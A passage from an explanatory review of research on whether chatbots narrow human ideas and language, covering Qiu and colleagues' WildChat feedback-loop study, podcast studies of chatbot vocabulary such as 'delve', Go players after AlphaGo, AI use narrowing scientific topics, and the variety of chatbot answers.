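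To measure variety, Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific concepts inside small clusters and small clusters inside larger ones. "Factory farming" and "animal welfare" might share a small cluster, while "factory farming" and "papal election" might have only the whole tree in common. The score is

D = 1 − log A / log T,

where T is the number of concepts in the tree. To find A, take random pairs of concepts from people's messages, divide T by the size of the smallest cluster that contains both, and average the results. D is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a cluster of 1,000, A would be 1,000 and D would be 0.5.

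Repetition strongly affects this score. If one pair in a thousand were the same concept twice and every other pair were unrelated, A would again be about 1,000 and D about 0.5. This would happen if a single concept made up 3% of all mentions. A fall in D may therefore mean that people's ideas in general have become more similar, or that many people have asked about one thing.

Over the year, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all subjects, variety fell for both models. Other measures of variety gave conflicting results for GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that variety may sometimes have risen because people were discovering more uses for chatbots.

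The stronger evidence comes from comparing the trend in variety just before and just after each time the site switched to a new version of a model. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. They consider this the first real-world evidence of the feedback loop, though they call it early-stage.

They then followed the most active 1% of users, taking account of each person's language, typical conversation length and other differences. On all six measures, new versions appeared to reduce the variety of a person's concepts, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

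### How the messages could narrow without people changing

Comparing trends before and after a switch to a new version helps rule out gradual causes. If more pensioners join the site every month, for example, that shouldn't suddenly change the trend on the day of the switch. But the product also changes that day, and people may respond by using it differently.

If a new chatbot version writes better essays, hundreds of students may start using it to ask about the same assigned question on euthanasia. The variety of conversations would then fall even though nobody's views have changed. Following the same users over time excludes the newcomers but doesn't account for changes in what existing users want. For example, someone who used to ask GPT-4 about everything might start using it only for long legal documents because the new version handles them better.

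Users may have divided their work between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which could also make variety fall for one model and rise for the other. Qiu and colleagues consider this possibility but doubt that it explains the large difference in moral and political concepts. They say they don't know why variety dropped after new versions arrived.

The data can't show whether training on users' messages caused the drops. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, any of which might affect what people ask. A company could test this directly by training two versions, one with recent user data and one without, and assigning them to users at random. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run a different experiment, using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

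Changes within a single conversation are easier to interpret. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) used WildChat to measure how much people and ChatGPT adopted each other's style. Across eight languages, ChatGPT adapted to its users far more than people usually adapt to one another, while users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they would have to another person. That is reassuring about any one conversation, but people normally adapt to many different friends and colleagues, whereas millions of users were adapting to the same few models.

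### How a shared adviser could lock in a mistake

Qiu and colleagues also model the loop mathematically. A group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of a country's farmland used for grazing. In every round, each person makes a new measurement with some random error. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with their own measurements.

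The trouble is that people treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They count that evidence again, report a more confident estimate to the AI, and hear it back in the next announcement. (Amin and colleagues' correlation neglect is a similar mistake.)

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, and n the number of people. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone eventually reaches the truth if nλ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but settles on a false value if it is greater. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. With a million, weights just above 0.001 would be enough, although the researchers note that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight in a larger group.

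Above the threshold, people keep making fresh, independent measurements but become too sure of the shared estimate to be influenced by them. Their confidence in that estimate grows exponentially, while each person's own evidence accumulates at a steady rate. In the mixing example, a constant supply of new variation always preserved some spread, but here it can't correct the error in the shared estimate.

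This assumes that nobody ever realises the AI is repeating what they told it, and that the AI learns about the world only from its users. The loop would weaken if the AI ran its own measurements or people checked its answer against an outside source.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words, with language models in place of people. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano opinions on one of four topics from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy, acting as an expert, read all 100 opinions and announced a summary. The 100 copies revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the expert. GPT-4.1 then placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

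On all four topics, the opinions converged towards one end of the scale, near either 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began in two opposing groups with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were around 0.9.

The simulation leaves out most of what might keep people's opinions different. The simulated people received no new evidence, had no friends with other views, and talked only to the expert. Language models also tend to conform more than people do, as the experiments on opinions showed. The move to the extremes is still interesting. A summary of evenly divided opinions ought to be near the middle, and in the mixing example, people who listen to a common source end up near its answer. Something in how GPT-4.1-Nano summarised or revised opinions must have pushed them towards the extremes, and people might not do the same.

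### Words that people picked up from ChatGPT

Spontaneous speech avoids the problem of authorship because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into a live conversation. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts, using episodes of the same podcasts from before and after 2022. They looked for words that had become much more common in writing after ChatGPT's release, and 20 of these occurred in the podcasts.

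Of the 20 words, 14 became more common and six less common. Five of the increases and two of the decreases were statistically significant. Use of the 20 words combined rose by about 23%, while their synonyms showed no clear change. The absolute numbers are tiny. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 occurrences per million words, so someone who speaks 16,000 words a day would say it about once every two weeks instead of every three.

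A much larger study tied the change more closely to ChatGPT. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues published *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* in 2024 and have since extended their data to April 2026. The data now include 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. To identify the words ChatGPT uses especially often, they had it edit texts from before its release and counted which words it added. For each of these words, they found a mix of other words whose use had followed the same pattern before ChatGPT, and used that mix to predict how common the word would have been without ChatGPT.

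Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common than predicted and eight less common. Thirteen of the increases and two of the decreases were clear. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, they found no similar rise. The table shows how far use of "delve" was above or below the prediction.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Most recent months |
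|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all subjects | +9% | −35% |

The rise was largest where people probably used ChatGPT most, and there was none in sports podcasts. Like the scientists in Geng and Trotta's study, podcasters seem to have dropped "delve" once it became known as a chatbot word, although newer models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common than predicted.

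Yakura and colleagues also showed that a short conversation with a chatbot can change which words people use. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers compare the size of this effect to the effect people have on one another in conversation.

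So people do take up words from models, often without knowing it, but neither podcast study measured whether their speech as a whole has become less varied. If the words ChatGPT favours were replacing others, one would expect the words it avoids to become less common. They did not in Yakura and colleagues' data.

The spread of a rare word can increase variety, just as a writing assistant can by making a minority view more common. If the share of speakers who say "delve" instead of "explore" rose from 5% to 10%, word choice across all speakers would become more varied.

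Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent check on model collapse, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno have a similar worry about people's lost independence. The evidence supports them for a few dozen words, but that is weak grounds for conclusions about the rest of the language, and weaker still for conclusions about what people believe, since someone who learned to say "meticulous" from a chatbot can use it to describe a cruel farmer or a kind one.

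### What professional Go players learned from AI

The board game Go provides the best record of people learning from a machine that plays better than they do. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and professionals soon had programs of similar strength to study with. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million decisions from professional games between 1950 and 2021.

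Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after AlphaGo. They also made more moves that nobody had played before, which the researchers think may explain part of the improvement. Lee, a world-class player, said AlphaGo had made him realise he needed to study more, whereas people in Acemoglu and colleagues' economic model respond to better AI by putting in less effort.

This is good evidence that people who learn from AI don't have to become more repetitive. It is weaker evidence that they added fresh variance, because a move can be new to people without being new to the programs. AlphaGo's successors often invaded a corner early, at a point that teachers had long told students to leave until later. Professionals copied the idea, which led to positions that people had rarely or never seen. Players will have come up with some of the new moves in those positions themselves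 and learned others from a program before the game.

As with stories, novelty doesn't guarantee diversity, because professionals may all have adopted the same few new openings. To check, researchers would have to compare the games that different professionals played in the same year. Even if they found a decline, they would have a hard time attributing it to AI, because the variety of openings had been falling since the 1980s. Shin and colleagues' data also end in 2021, only about five years after the match with Lee.

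Go differs from most subjects people discuss with chatbots because every game has a winner. A player who tries a strange move finds out within hours whether it worked, and a program can estimate how much it helped or hurt. New ideas therefore survive or disappear according to how well they work, even when most people misjudge them.

Players also have a reason to differ from one another. Opponents can easily prepare for a professional who always plays the opening the program rates highest, so a slightly worse move that surprises them may be the better choice. People who repeat a chatbot's moral opinion face no such disadvantage, and agreeing with everyone else may even make conversation easier.

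### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists also compete, but for publications and citations, which they don't necessarily gain by working on something different. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans used a language model to identify which of about 41 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. But the papers that used AI covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics.

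This resembles what Doshi and Hauser found with stories, where individuals gain but the group's work becomes less varied. The cause is probably different, because the papers go back to 1980 and most of the AI in them analysed data rather than writing or suggesting anything. A biologist who trains a program to recognise proteins needs data on many proteins, so she is drawn towards subjects where that data exists. Two biologists could therefore end up on the same topic without either having read anything a model wrote.

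The gains in output and citations may also overstate what AI did for individual scientists, because those who were already ambitious and well funded were probably quicker to adopt it. This objection applies less to the narrower range of topics, but scientists with similar interests may have adopted AI together, which would make their papers alike for reasons that have little to do with the tools.

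The clearest sign of narrowing in science so far comes from AI used as a research instrument. A similar measurement for chatbots would have to compare the questions scientists chose before and after they started using chatbots. The vocabulary of conference papers can't show this, because different authors could describe the same experiment in different words.

### What chatbots offer and what people take from them

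Researchers can measure the variety of chatbots' answers more easily than the variety of people's ideas, because they can ask a model the same question as often as they like. But these measurements cover only what people are exposed to. How much people absorb depends on whether they read the answer, believe it and remember it.

In the comparison with Google described earlier, Wright and colleagues measured variety as the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the ones they collected. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, averaging 2,621 claims per topic, compared with at least 3,110 for the Google results. Variety increased with each new version in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. A steady narrowing of what people are offered therefore looks less likely than it did in 2023.

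Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same claims more consistently. Letting a model read web pages before answering made its claims much more varied. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if chatbots write most of those pages.

These scores come from asking each model about a topic in 200 different ways. They describe what a large group of users could see collectively, but any one user sees only a few answers. If a chatbot's answers became longer but less varied overall, each person might learn about more claims than before while the population as a whole learned about fewer.

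In the climate study by Peter and colleagues, post-training made renewable energy far more prominent. The odds that an answer mentioned it were about 45 times as high for large post-trained assistants as for small models without post-training. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. If 5% of the small models' answers mentioned renewable energy, about 70% of the large assistants' answers would, or 14 times as many.

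Post-training also made models less likely to mention alternative economic systems, social and political change, or nuclear power. The commercial models in the study did mention nuclear power and carbon pricing, but rarely mentioned alternative economic systems or social and political change. When asked about poverty and homelessness, post-trained models were more likely to propose retraining workers or a universal basic income and less likely to propose reforms for landlords or pensions.

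The wording of the questions probably made the answers narrower than many users would find them. Most prompts were like asking for the best solution to the climate crisis in one sentence, which leaves little room for a second idea. Asking the commercial models to brainstorm before answering brought back a few of the missing topics. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, stayed closer to the original range.

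A climate scientist who asks a chatbot for climate solutions and gets solar panels and carbon pricing already knows what the answer leaves out, and her own list of solutions may not change. A fourteen-year-old who asks the same question for homework may never have heard of any solution. To measure how much people adopt a chatbot's answers, researchers would have to ask both to list solutions without a chatbot some weeks later.
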